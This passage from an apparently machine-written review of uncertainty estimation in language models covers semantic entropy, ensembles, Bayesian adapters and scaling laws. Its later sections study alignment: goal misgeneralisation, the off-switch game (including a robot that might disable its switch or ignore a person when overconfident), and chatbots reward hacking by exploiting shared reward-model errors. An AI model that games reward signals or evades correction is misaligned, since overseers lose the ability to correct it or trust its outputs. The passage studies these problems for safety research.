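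A strict safety target is hard to meet when many questions tie at a semantic entropy of zero. Suppose 400 out of 1,000 questions score zero, and the model gets 60 of those 400 wrong. No threshold can separate the 60 wrong answers from the 340 right ones. The strictest threshold that lets the system answer any questions lets it answer all 400, so 15% of its answers are wrong, although the AUROC over all 1,000 questions could still be high.

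Phillips and colleagues found a similar floor in practice. With Ministral on biomedical questions, no entropy-based score could bring the error rate down to 15% unless the system refused nearly every question. Combining entropy with the correctness probe lowered that floor and improved detection on all three datasets when averaged over the four models. But it didn't reliably help semantic entropy meet its error targets on the hardest medical questions.

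Adding the probe means giving up one of semantic entropy's main advantages, that it needs no labelled answers. In the Nature experiments, a similar classifier got worse on unfamiliar kinds of question. A hospital with a steady supply of checked answers could reasonably use both scores, but the probe would be harder to keep reliable in a general chatbot. The models in this study were small, and Phillips and colleagues note that larger ones may fail differently.

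### Whether the score measures missing knowledge

All the sampled answers come from one set of weights, so the mutual information is zero and semantic entropy corresponds entirely to the average member entropy. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) therefore classifies semantic entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty.

The Nature paper describes confabulations as hallucinations caused by a lack of knowledge, though its analysis does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The description is reasonable because more data would often settle the answer. Suppose a model names one town as an obscure poet's birthplace half the time and another town the other half. Its semantic entropy is 0.69 nats, and training it on the poet's biography would bring this close to zero. But a model asked to toss a fair coin should also score 0.69, however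 much data it has seen.

The score therefore covers both kinds of uncertainty. It works best as a sign of missing knowledge when a clear question has only one right answer, because little else would then make the meaning of the answers vary. It works badly on open questions. A model asked to name a European river could give ten different correct answers and score 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. A system that refused high-scoring questions would refuse this one, and probably many requests for advice or stories.

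A low score is also weak evidence of knowledge. Another model trained on the same data might consistently give a different answer, and samples from one model cannot reveal that disagreement. Kuhn and colleagues expected an ensemble to improve their results, but training several large models usually costs too much. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues likewise point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) that the standard split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty needs a distribution over a model's weights, which are very numerous and often inaccessible. According to *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026), most later methods still rely on how often one model gives each answer. Its own method instead compares the probabilities that several predictors give to the same candidate answers.

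The model's hidden states may contain information that the sampled answers do not. Liang and colleagues give the example of a mathematics question to which a very small Qwen model gave the same wrong answer each time. Semantic entropy was low, but the hidden state lay near a direction associated with uncertainty. This is only one example, but it fits the finding that a correctness probe could tell some correct answers from incorrect ones when entropy was zero.

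### Comparisons with simpler scores

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison of 21 uncertainty methods on models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. The models did trivia, school mathematics and programming tasks, answering both directly and after writing out their reasoning. Deg and EigV, two simpler methods based on agreement between sampled answers, did best overall.

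Deg is one minus the average similarity between sampled answers, and EigV estimates the number of distinct meanings on a continuous scale. In the earlier example with groups of six, three and one, Deg is $1 - (36 + 9 + 1)/100 = 0.54$ and EigV is 3 if similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups. Neither measure needs token probabilities. Their success supports sampling answers and comparing their meanings, but suggests that the particular entropy formula is not essential.

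The ranking of methods depended on the task and on whether the model wrote out its reasoning. When it does, agreement between answers is harder to interpret, because the model can reach the same final answer through inconsistent chains of reasoning. Ou and colleagues also found that larger models had lower uncertainty on every method that uses the model's internals. Unless accuracy rises to match, more wrong answers will have uncertainty scores near zero.

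Comparing results across papers is difficult because researchers define a correct answer in different ways. Liang and colleagues criticise the field for often leaving this definition implicit. Of the two main OATML papers, the one from 2023 counted an answer as correct if enough of its words overlapped with the reference, while the one from 2024 used GPT-4 to compare the meanings. A change in score between the two papers is therefore weak evidence about the method.

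Asking a model how confident it is would be simpler than any of these methods and needs only one extra reply. In the biography test, semantic entropy did better than GPT-4's own verdict on whether a claim was likely to be true. It also beat P(True) on the OPT models and, on average, on the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models. Ou and colleagues object that a model's judgement of itself varies with the wording of the prompt, which adds another source of uncertainty. But the models in these comparisons all date from 2022 and 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues saw P(True) improve as models grew, so semantic entropy may have a smaller lead in current models, or none.

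## Ensembles and Bayesian fine-tuning of large language models

Semantic entropy uses answers sampled from a single set of weights. Dropout sampling and ensembles vary the weights, but researchers rarely apply either to a whole large language model.

### Obstacles to dropout and full ensembles

An ensemble multiplies the computation needed for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and for every answer. Five models with 70 billion weights each have 350 billion in total, and each new token needs a pass through all five. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*, identify both increases in computation as obstacles to ensembles of language models.

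MC dropout avoids extra training only if the network was already trained with dropout. Many developers now pretrain language models without it, because a model that sees most of its text only once or a few times is unlikely to overfit. Switching off units in such a model at test time degrades its predictions, because it was not trained to work without them. Gal and Ghahramani's derivation does not cover this case, since it starts from the loss used in dropout training.

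Many of the strongest models also run only on their developers' servers, and customers receive just text and sometimes token probabilities. Without the weights, customers can't apply dropout or train new ensemble members. Even companies that publish the weights usually keep the training data private. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) point out that this rules out a standard Laplace approximation, which uses the training data to calculate how tightly the data constrain each weight.

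### Varying only an adapter

Engineers often fine-tune a pretrained language model with a low-rank adapter (LoRA). They freeze a weight matrix $W$ and learn a correction $BA$ to add to it, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the about 16.8 million in $W$, so storing ten adapters takes little space.

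This makes it practical to apply Bayesian methods to the adapter alone. The simplest approach is to train several adapters from different random starts and treat them as an ensemble. A Laplace approximation trains one adapter and fits a bell curve around its weights using the fine-tuning data, which the engineer does have. BLoB (Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation) learns a mean and a spread for each weight in $A$ during fine-tuning, much as mean-field inference does. The papers that introduced these methods report better calibration than with ordinary fine-tuning, mostly on multiple-choice questions, where a program can read off the probability of each option.

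Another option is to sample the model's weights. Sommer and Rügamer base their case for sampling mainly on much smaller networks, but they cite a test in which Duffield and colleagues (2025) sampled 218 million of Llama 3's 8 billion weights, about 3%. The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs rose from 80 with ordinary fine-tuning to 95, while the average loss on English text got slightly worse, from 4.20 to 4.40. The baseline was a single fine-tuned model, so the test does not show that sampling beats an ensemble of adapters. It also did not measure how well sampling detects wrong answers.

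A posterior over the adapter captures uncertainty only about what the model could have learned from the fine-tuning data. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on 500 discharge letters. The adapted models may summarise an unusual letter differently, which would be a useful warning. But they all share the same frozen base model, so if that model learned something false about a drug in pretraining, most of them will probably repeat it.

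### Estimates without an ensemble

Grünefeld and colleagues estimate how much a prediction would change if the weights were slightly different, without drawing any samples. Let $\theta^*$ be the trained weights and $g$ the gradient of the predicted probability $p$, which records how fast $p$ changes as each weight changes. If the posterior over weights has covariance $\Sigma$, then

$$p(\theta) \approx p(\theta^*) + g^\top(\theta - \theta^*), \qquad \mathrm{Var}[p(\theta)] \approx g^\top \Sigma\, g$$

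Computing the weight covariance $\Sigma$ is infeasible for a large model, so the method treats every weight as equally uncertain and independent of the others. The estimate then reduces to $\lVert g \rVert^2$, the sum of the squared gradients, which takes one forward and one backward pass to compute.

Treating all weights alike discards information about which weights the training data constrained, but Grünefeld and colleagues reply that estimating $\Sigma$ from substitute data can be worse. They fine-tuned a small language model on posts from 20 online newsgroups, then estimated $\Sigma$ either from all the posts or from posts on one group of topics. When they treated all weights alike, the uncertainty ranking had a rank correlation of 0.979 with the ranking from the full data. Estimates from a single group of topics reached only 0.920 to 0.962, and they understated uncertainty most on that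 group's own topics.

The method was much worse at predicting errors. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, its combined estimate of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty detected wrong answers with an AUROC of only 63. On TriviaQA it was close to guessing, whereas semantic entropy had scored between 75 and 88 in the comparison by Phillips and colleagues, although with different models. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about the weights is more informative when plausible answers conflict than when a question tests memorised facts. If so, the method would miss many invented facts.

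Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, instead use small "draft" models. Some systems already run a draft model to propose several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass, to speed up writing. Park and colleagues train several drafts on separate portions of data. With $q_k$ the prediction of draft $k$, $\bar q$ the drafts' average and $p_T$ the large model's prediction averaged over its posterior, their estimate is

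$$\mathbb{E}_k\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_k \,\|\, p_T)\big] = \mathbb{E}_k\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_k \,\|\, \bar q)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, p_T)$$

The first term on the right measures disagreement among the drafts, and the second measures how far their average lies from the large model's. To approximate $p_T$, they train one more model to imitate randomly perturbed copies of the large model.

Using draft models with 3 billion weights to estimate the uncertainty of a target model with 8 billion reduced the estimation error on school mathematics problems by up to 37% compared with baselines. The method also detected wrong answers about as well as one that repeatedly perturbs the target, with little extra computation. However, the 37% figure is based on error measured against three copies of the target with random noise added to their weights. A good match shows that the drafts can predict how the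 target reacts to this noise, which the researchers chose and which may not resemble the uncertainty left by the training data. The drafts might also disagree about a fact that the target reliably gets right.

### Collapse in larger networks

Even with enough compute for full ensembles, their members might disagree less as the models grow. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse. Andreas Kirsch had also worked on DDU and BatchBALD.

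He starts with an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose the probability that a single network assigns to a class has a standard deviation of 0.2 across training runs. The average of 16 independent networks then has a standard deviation of $0.2/\sqrt{16} = 0.05$. For small differences, mutual information grows roughly with the square of the spread, so it is about 16 times smaller for an ensemble of these averages than for an ensemble of single networks. It approaches zero as the inner ensembles grow.

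The individual networks still disagree. By the chain rule for mutual information, their total disagreement equals the disagreement between groups plus the average disagreement within a group. After averaging, nearly all of it is within the groups, so comparing the groups' final predictions misses it.

Kirsch tested this with 24 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, comparing them first individually and then in groups of up to 12. As the groups grew, mutual information on images of house numbers shrank, and the AUROC for detecting those images slowly declined. Kirsch notes that this modest decline was enough to erase the advantage of the best methods over plain softmax scores. Groups of 12 leave only two groups to compare, which alone would roughly halve the measured mutual information. But averaging 12 networks cuts the variance twelvefold, so most of the fall in mutual information should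 be real.

More speculatively, Kirsch claims that one large network behaves like an ensemble. A wide layer sums over many units, which may average out differences just as an explicit ensemble does. To support this, he trained ten-member ensembles of small networks on handwritten digits, using progressively wider layers. As the layers widened, mutual information fell on clear digits, ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. He connects this to a theory under which infinitely wide networks, given suitable training settings, all learn the same function regardless of their random start.

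Kirsch then tried to recover the hidden disagreement. He extracted ten smaller networks from one wide digit classifier by learning which weights to keep, rewarding subsets that fitted the training data and differed from one another. Their mutual information nearly matched that of ten separately trained networks. But the procedure rewards differences, so finding some is weak evidence that the wide network had already been averaging them. The extracted networks were also worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the original network's entropy. Kirsch acknowledges that the results do not prove his explanation.

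It is also unclear how much the collapse weakens disagreement as a warning signal. In the digit experiment, wider networks detected unfamiliar images slightly better, even though they disagreed less. The clearer danger is that a large model could almost never trigger an alarm threshold chosen for a small one.

Falling disagreement can also accompany real learning. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, Qchohi and Rossi (2026) trained small networks similar to language models to infer an arithmetic rule from examples in the prompt. Epistemic uncertainty dropped sharply at about the time a network stopped memorising and began to solve new problems. A drop in disagreement is therefore ambiguous unless researchers also measure the models' remaining error.

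### Visible and shared error

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured both quantities in language models. They start from the next-token loss, $-\log q(y)$, where $q(y)$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Part of the average loss is irreducible because many sentences can continue in several ways. The rest is reducible, and for a calibrated model they identify it with epistemic uncertainty because it reflects information in the context that the model did not use.

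They then split the reducible loss in two. Let $\bar L$ be the average loss of the members, $L_{\text{ens}}$ the loss of their combined prediction and $E$ the irreducible loss. Then

$$\underbrace{\bar L - E}_{\text{reducible loss}} = \underbrace{(\bar L - L_{\text{ens}})}_{\text{visible: disagreement}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{ens}} - E)}_{\text{invisible: shared error}}$$

They mostly combine members by averaging their log-probabilities and rescaling. The first part then depends only on how much the members' predictions differ, so one can compute it for a given context without knowing the next token.

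Suppose there are two possible next tokens and the first is always right, so the irreducible loss is zero.

| Probability that each member gives the right token | Average loss (nats) | Visible part | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| 20% and 20% | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |

In the second row, the ensemble members do worse but still agree, so their errors can't be detected from disagreement. Members can share an error because they are all too small to represent the right answer. A posterior over the weights of one fixed architecture cannot reveal this problem, even with exact inference, because no setting of the weights is good enough.

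Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared public models on web text from August 2026, which reduces the chance that the models had seen it in training. Members of each Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi collection differ only in random seed, while the Qwen ensembles pair models of similar size from two generations. The researchers also trained small models that predict text character by character. In every family, the two parts of the loss, disagreement and shared error, fell with model size $N$ roughly as $N^{-\gamma}$ and $N^{-\alpha}$, respectively.

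| Model family | $\gamma$ (disagreement) | $\alpha$ (shared error) | Fall in disagreement at ten times the size | Fall in shared error at ten times the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataDecide, C4 text | 0.162 | 0.240 | 31% | 42% |
| DataDecide, Dolma text | 0.152 | 0.256 | 30% | 45% |
| Qwen | 0.118 | 0.276 | 24% | 47% |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 | 37% | 53% |
| Character models | 0.082 | 0.170 | 17% | 32% |

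The paper gives two values of $\gamma$ for Pythia, 0.138 and 0.200, both below the $\alpha$ of 0.285. Mutual information fell at a similarly slow rate.

Because shared error falls faster, disagreement makes up a growing share of the remaining reducible loss. If disagreement were 20% of that loss in a small Qwen-type model, these exponents would make it about 34% in a model 100 times larger, even though the disagreement itself would have fallen by 42%.

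The main weakness is that nobody knows the irreducible loss of web text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a central estimate of 0.317 nats per byte and a range from 0.260 to 0.334. The estimate affects the shared error but not the measured disagreement, and with some values the visible share grows only slowly. Another pair of formulas also fits their data about equally well, so extrapolation to much larger models is uncertain.

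They also tested whether disagreement identifies the contexts where a model has most to learn, using a larger or stronger model as a stand-in for the truth. In the larger public models, disagreement tracked the estimated reducible loss better than either entropy or a probe trained on hidden states. This is encouraging, but a mistake shared by the ensemble and the stand-in would not count as an error.

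In the character models, disagreement changed little with more training data once training had passed an early stage. This fits the definition of epistemic uncertainty badly, because disagreement should have kept falling if it measured everything the models could still learn from more data. It was higher, however, on music notation, chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs, as a signal of unfamiliarity should be.

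If the fitted laws continue to hold, ensembles above a certain model size will predict better than one larger model with the same total budget. In most comparisons on ordinary web text, the single larger model still predicted better, but its lead generally narrowed as model size increased. Ensembles predicted better in some comparisons on specialised text.

### Branching from a shared training run

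Developers could save money by training one model most of the way and then making several copies, each of which sees the remaining data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that this loses much of the disagreement. If the copies share the first $b$ units of a training run of length $T$, the share of disagreement lost, compared with fully separate runs, is approximately

$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

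| Share of training in common | Disagreement lost |
|---|---|
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 90% | 82% |

The formula comes from character models that shared up to 62.5% of training, so the bottom row is an extrapolation. The formula must also fail near the end of training, because copies that share the whole run are identical and cannot disagree.

LoRA adapters lost even more disagreement. Pairs that started from a checkpoint 62.5% of the way through training disagreed two to four times less than copies in which every weight could change. By the formula, those full copies retain about 30% of the disagreement between independent runs, so the adapters would retain roughly 8% to 15%. Even when their rank was raised to half the model's width, the adapters had less than half the disagreement of the full copies. De Jong and colleagues had similarly found that three copies of a pretrained image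 network hardly disagreed after fine-tuning.

Rewarding ensemble members for differing increased their disagreement at every model size but made the individual members worse, and the two effects largely cancelled out in the ensemble's loss.

This is consistent with reports that Bayesian adapters improve calibration. Those studies compare adapters with ordinary fine-tuning of the same base model, whereas Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compare adapters with separately pretrained models. An adapter ensemble can improve the probabilities on a narrow task and still leave out most of the uncertainty about what the base model has learned.

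### How the two scaling results compare

Kirsch agrees with Ravanbakhsh and colleagues that disagreement falls as models grow, but they differ on whether it falls faster than the uncertainty it is supposed to measure. Kirsch warns that large models may seriously understate epistemic uncertainty. In his digit experiment, disagreement fell while accuracy stayed about the same, so disagreement shrank relative to the errors. In the language models, the errors shrank faster than the disagreement.

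The study by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues is the better guide to language models because Kirsch tested none, and digit classification is so easy that a wider network has little left to improve. But Ravanbakhsh and colleagues scored predictions of the next piece of text, whereas a user needs to know whether a whole answer is true. They also call for larger ensembles of separately trained models to check the trend. For now, their results weaken the case that scale alone makes ensembles useless, but they do not show that an ensemble would catch a current chatbot's invented answers.

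### Open-ended text and conversation

Papamarkou and colleagues, among them Tim Rudner, argue that large models need Bayesian deep learning because these models make confident mistakes. They asked two chatbots whether "osmium tetroxide" was the correct name for the chemical formula of sulfuric acid. Bing Chat answered yes with 100% confidence, and a LLaMA 2 model answered yes with 90%. Papamarkou and colleagues also expect Bayesian methods to help when fine-tuning data are scarce and when developers choose which human judgements to collect.

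The argument is stronger for fine-tuning than for the chemistry example. With little fine-tuning data, many adapters fit about equally well, and averaging over them is computationally feasible and useful. But nobody has shown that a posterior over weights would have corrected the chatbots' mistake, which most models trained on similar text might share. Looking up the formula would settle the question far more easily.

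The 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* is more cautious, concluding that Bayesian and ensemble methods transfer only partly to generated text. Most current scores correlate with errors but do not estimate any clearly defined quantity, so a score that works for one model or prompt may not work for another. The survey leaves open whether epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be soundly separated in free-form text. The gains measured so far support this caution, since they come mostly from multiple-choice questions, detection of unfamiliar inputs and next-token prediction.

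Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* that the usual distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty loses its meaning when a chatbot can ask for missing information. For example, the uncertainty from an ambiguous question seems aleatoric until the chatbot asks what the user meant. The researchers propose studying questions that leave out necessary details, follow-up questions, and ways to explain uncertainty in words instead of a single number.

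Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, keep the term "epistemic" but apply it to any uncertainty that an available action could reduce. If $C$ is extra context, such as a clarification or a retrieved document, the amount it should remove from the uncertainty about an answer $Y$ to question $x$ is

$$H[p(Y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{C}\big[H[p(Y \mid x, C)]\big]$$

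Suppose a user asks when "the war" ended and the model gives 1918 and 1945 equal probability. The semantic entropy is 0.69 nats, and asking which war the user means would remove nearly all of it. The entropy is the same if the model gives equal probability to two birthplaces for an obscure poet, but in that case a clarifying question would not reduce it, while a biography would.

This proposal partly answers Kirchhof and colleagues, because the categories keep a clear meaning once someone states which actions are available. Bickford Smith and colleagues reached a similar view for ordinary data collection. The practical difficulty is predicting which clarifications or documents the program might receive. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the language model could simulate these, but if the simulations never include the user's real meaning, the program would underestimate the value of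 asking for clarification.

The problem grows when a model acts over many steps. If an agent has a 98% chance of getting each of 20 independent steps right, it has only a 67% chance of getting them all right. In practice the steps are rarely independent, since an early mistake changes what the agent sees next. In *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) write that most research still tests single questions and answers, although companies increasingly use agents for complex tasks. The problems they list are the choice of estimator, the need to combine uncertainty from different sources, the way uncertainty changes during an interaction, and the lack of detailed benchmarks.

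## Whether uncertainty estimates address misalignment or only reliability

A chatbot that invents a poet's birthplace errs because it lacks a fact, but a misaligned system may have all the relevant facts and still pursue an aim that its developers or users did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, drew this distinction for agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. When conditions change, an agent may stop acting sensibly, which is a failure of capability, or it may keep its skills and use them to pursue the wrong goal, which they call goal misgeneralisation. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous because a capable agent can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes.

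Their main example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. In another test, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward was correct in both cases, but it was consistent with more than one goal. Developers can also reward the wrong thing, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats as a separate source of misalignment called goal misspecification.

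OATML's methods were built to detect ignorance. The best argument that uncertainty also helps with misalignment is about an agent that is unsure what people want.

### An agent with an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that a person can switch off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow or veto it. The action is worth $U$ to the person, and switching off is worth zero. The robot tries to maximise this value, but it has only a probability distribution over $U$.

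Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$ on average. If the robot waits, a well-informed person allows the action when it is good and vetoes it when it is bad, so waiting is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the off switch alone. In general, its incentive to wait is

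$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this incentive is never negative if the person always chooses correctly. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Nobody has to program the robot to value its off switch, because the person's decision gives it information about what it is trying to achieve.

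The robot's incentive to wait shrinks as it grows more certain that the action is good. If the robot gives the action a probability $p$ of being good, with $p$ at least one half, and the person chooses wrongly with probability $e$, the incentive in this example is $10(1 - p - e)$. The robot should wait only if the person's error rate is lower than the robot's estimate of the probability that the action is bad.

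| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, person never wrong | Waiting, person wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

A robot that is 99% sure does better by ignoring a person who is wrong 5% of the time. Sometimes ignoring the person is right. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But ignoring the person would be dangerous if the robot's 99% confidence were unjustified. They conclude that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. This is the closest link between the off-switch game and Bayesian deep learning, because overconfidence is the defect that Bayesian methods are meant to fix.

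Making the robot artificially unsure is a poor substitute for accurate uncertainty. In the simulations in "The Off-Switch Game", the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true posterior, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. "The Off-Switch Game" also acknowledges that the person is the robot's only source of information in the game. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

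A larger limitation is that the game assumes the robot already wants what is best for the person. Suppose the robot instead gets 10 for completing the action, whatever the person thinks. It then gets 10 by acting at once but only 6 on average by waiting, because the person vetoes the action 40% of the time. Uncertainty about the person's wishes gives this robot no reason to wait. The game shows how a well-intentioned agent can stay correctable, but not how to give an agent those intentions.

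The uncertainty in the game also differs from what dropout or an ensemble measures. *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)*, a forum post, surveys these methods and finds them less relevant to alignment than its author had expected. Networks learn aleatoric uncertainty from labelled data, but nobody has correct labels for human values. Researchers usually measure epistemic uncertainty by how much models produced by the same procedure differ, which leaves out doubt about whether that procedure conveys what people want. For example, five networks could agree perfectly on which answers raters will choose, even if the raters often choose answers that flatter them.

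### Reward models that share an error

Developers face a practical version of this problem when they train a chatbot to earn high scores from a preference model, also called a reward model. The chatbot can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, so its scores keep rising while its answers get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation, or reward hacking.

An ensemble of reward models can help if its members make different errors. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares plain averaging with two more cautious rules. One uses the lowest score, and the other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. The scores below are invented.

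| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Fools one model | 4.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Fools all five | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Under plain averaging, the answer that one model overrates ranks above the sound answer. Both cautious rules correct this, but no rule rejects the answer that all five models overrate.

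Coste and colleagues used a model with 7 billion weights in place of human judges and trained five much smaller reward models on its choices. They mislabelled a quarter of the choices to imitate human disagreement. When a program picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final quality by as much as 75% over a single reward model. Overoptimisation occurred with plain averaging but not with the cautious rules. When they trained the chatbot, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for drifting from the original model to prevent overoptimisation. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, and it noticeably reduced quality.

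These results may have been unusually favourable because random mislabelling gives reward models no consistent error to learn. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a more mixed conclusion. They built some ensembles from separately pretrained models and others from one pretrained model fine-tuned several times. For Reddit posts, they used each kind of ensemble, and a single reward model, to pick the best of several candidate summaries, which they compared with the original model's summary. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher 90% of the time when the separately pretrained ensemble picked it, 87.3% when the separately fine-tuned ensemble did and 85.3% when the single reward model did.

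Even ensembles whose members were pretrained separately rewarded bad habits. An assistant trained for helpfulness came to write about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the human preference data had that format. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy on news articles, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the chance of errors. In each case, all the ensemble members made the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes the assistant's answers far from the preference data, where every reward model extrapolates in the same wrong direction. They expect that MC dropout may fail in the same way.

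Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why disagreement cannot reveal these errors. Suppose each of $J$ judges has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$. If the judges are equally generous overall, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average error}) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

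If five judges each have error variance $\sigma^2 = 1$, raising the correlation between their errors from 0 to 0.9 increases the error variance of their average from 0.2 to 0.92. It also lowers their expected disagreement from 0.8 to 0.08, so the judges agree more even though their average is less reliable.

Afrin and Shihab also proved that no one can detect a shared error from the scores alone. If every judge overrates flattering answers by one point, the scores look exactly as they would if flattering answers really were one point better. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as an exact test of whether a program works. The risk increases as a system searches through more answers. Their upper bound on how much the judges overrate the winning answer, apart from any constant offset, grows with $\sqrt{\log K}$ for $K$ candidates, so it doubles between 10 candidates and 10,000.

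Adding more evaluators does not correct a bias they all share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on a growing ensemble of reward models approaches the best result if the models are unbiased, but the wrong one if they share a bias. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on school mathematics with several evaluators improved at first, but later its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Similarly, active learning that chooses which comparisons to label by how much the reward models disagree overlooks those that every model gets wrong.

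### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent might avoid pursuing the wrong goal by asking a person for help whenever its surroundings look unfamiliar. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) argues for this formally, including when the agent cannot undo a mistake. Under standard assumptions, its agent eventually performs nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often. But the agent needs a measure of how similar two situations are, and what it learns in one situation must carry over to similar ones.

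Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested the idea in CoinRun. They trained one agent with the coin always at the end of the level and an expert agent with the coin in random places. When the first agent's uncertainty passed a threshold, the expert chose the next move. They tried five measures of uncertainty based on the first agent's probabilities for its possible actions, including entropy, and ran each experiment on 1,000 levels.

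Asking for help improved the results, but the agent rarely asked when it reached the misplaced coin. It asked most often at the far right wall, after it had run past the coin. Asking at random times worked significantly better than using any of the five measures to decide when to ask. A separate detector of unusual images did only about as well as random asking, even when it used the agent's own features.

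The agent's features seem to have left out the coin. Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the new levels to decide when to ask. The controller given the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller given only the agent's features asked 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% without one. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were. This resembles feature collapse in image classifiers.

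Trinh and colleagues did not test dropout or an ensemble of agents, either of which might do better than one agent's action probabilities. But Langosco and colleagues found the same wrong goal across several random seeds, so separately trained agents would probably all have run past the coin.

In one sense, goal misgeneralisation is still a problem of epistemic uncertainty, because the original training levels fit both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level, and more data can distinguish them. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) automates the search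 for useful training levels by selecting those where the agent falls furthest short of what it could achieve.

A learner that treated both goals as possible would have good reason to ask which was right as soon as they required different actions. Ordinary training instead produces an agent that pursues one of them, and its action probabilities don't reflect the uncertainty about which goal is right.

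### When the system knows what its developers want

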